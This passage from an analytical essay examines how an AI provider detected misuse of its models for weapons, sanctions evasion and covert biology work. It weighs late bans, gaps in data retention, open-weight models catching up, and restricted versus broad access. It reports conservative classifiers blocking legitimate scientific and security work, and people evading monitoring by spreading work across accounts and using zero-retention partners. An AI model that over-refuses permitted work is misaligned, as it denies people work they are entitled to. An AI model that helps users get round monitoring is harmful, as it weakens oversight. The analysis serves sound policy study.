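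Another group, probably Russian freelancers, used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without a person's approval. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so those accounts would have looked innocent even to a careful reviewer. A defence researcher in China built software for planning attacks on air defences, then changed the practice scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

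In the other Russian case, which involved no weapon design, a procurement manager asked Claude to find suppliers and write emails requesting prices, while hiding that the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic acknowledged that each request looked mundane. The manager gave the scheme away by having Claude write briefings that openly described it as a way around European trade controls, much as propagandists had exposed themselves in reports to their bosses.

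Anthropic says it found the four weapons-development cases through internal investigations. It has since added classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development, which may help it detect such cases earlier. In most cases, the report gives no date for the first forbidden request, so readers can't tell how long those cases went undetected.

### When a ban comes too late

A ban can prevent only the harm that the user hasn't done yet. If a provider bans a spammer on day 10 of a planned 100-day campaign, it prevents about nine-tenths of the messages. But if a weapons developer needs only one correct answer, banning them after they get it prevents almost nothing.

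Anthropic banned the Yemeni group's accounts, for example, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, and Anthropic can't take it back.

A provider can also miss a spam or propaganda campaign, study it and catch later ones. But one missed attempt to build a weapon could kill thousands of people, so a monitor that catches 99 attempts out of 100 may still not be good enough. Checking people before giving them access is therefore worth much more trouble for the most capable models than it was for developers launching chatbots in 2020.

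Late detection can still be useful. A grant application comes long before a finished pathogen, so a warning at that stage can leave months or years to act. Finding someone who will act is difficult, however. Anthropic shared its findings on the first biology case with governments, but if a researcher's own government is funding the work, the local police are unlikely to stop it.

### Users and models that no provider monitors

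Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable and Mythos so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. It then deletes the data in almost all cases, so investigators who first become suspicious in the second month may have little left to examine.

Some customers store even less. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention from the verification programme. Under the current rules, an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations are exempt or how they qualify. The exempt organisations may well be among its most trustworthy customers, and hospitals and banks have good reasons to want privacy. But after approving them, Anthropic has to rely on classifiers that act during the conversation. The covert biology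 platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. A classifier still blocked the grant application, but the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid approval and monitoring. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best of these models were an average of four months behind the best closed models overall. In October it estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

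The top open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber ranking was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In August the company was offering it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October Epoch AI was listing it as open-weight, so the restriction gave only brief protection, if any. Epoch AI then showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

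These models may also have weak safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on hacking and risky biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Approval in advance can protect people only until open-weight models catch up. If Anthropic restricts a hacking capability in April and open-weight models match it six or seven months later, anyone can get that capability by October or November. Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Restricted release gives defenders time to fix their software, but this helps only if enough of them get the model and use that time.

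### The case for broad access

Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that if attackers can download a strong model, restricting access to a similar one mostly hurts honest people. He agrees with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In his reading, the agencies had concluded that it was no longer possible to reserve powerful hacking capabilities for well-meaning users.

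Uren is right about capabilities that open-weight models already have, but this may not make all restrictions moot, because the best closed models keep improving too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A provider could restrict a new capability for a few months, then loosen the rules as open-weight models catch up.

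Approval in advance delays some honest users and excludes others. A new testing firm without an accreditation has to wait until it is a year old to get Red Team Access, and an independent researcher can't apply for that tier at all, however skilled. Many important software projects depend on a few volunteers, who are less likely than a bank to have a compliance department to collect certificates. Anthropic says its reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, while a criminal can download a different model without waiting for approval.

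False alarms affect people who never wanted special access. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and would send some legitimate scientific and security work to Opus. The founder of a company that routes requests between models later said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic then cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users, alongside the larger cut for biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers who leave may move to a provider with weaker monitoring.

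Anthropic has responded to some of this by letting individuals apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and it aims to answer within two days. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that fix open-source software.

The case for broad access is strongest in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone. It is weaker in biology, because a laboratory can't protect the whole population from a new virus the way a software update can fix a flaw. A sensible policy would therefore allow broad access to hacking capabilities sooner than to the most dangerous biological ones, even if open-weight models were equally close to catching up in both.
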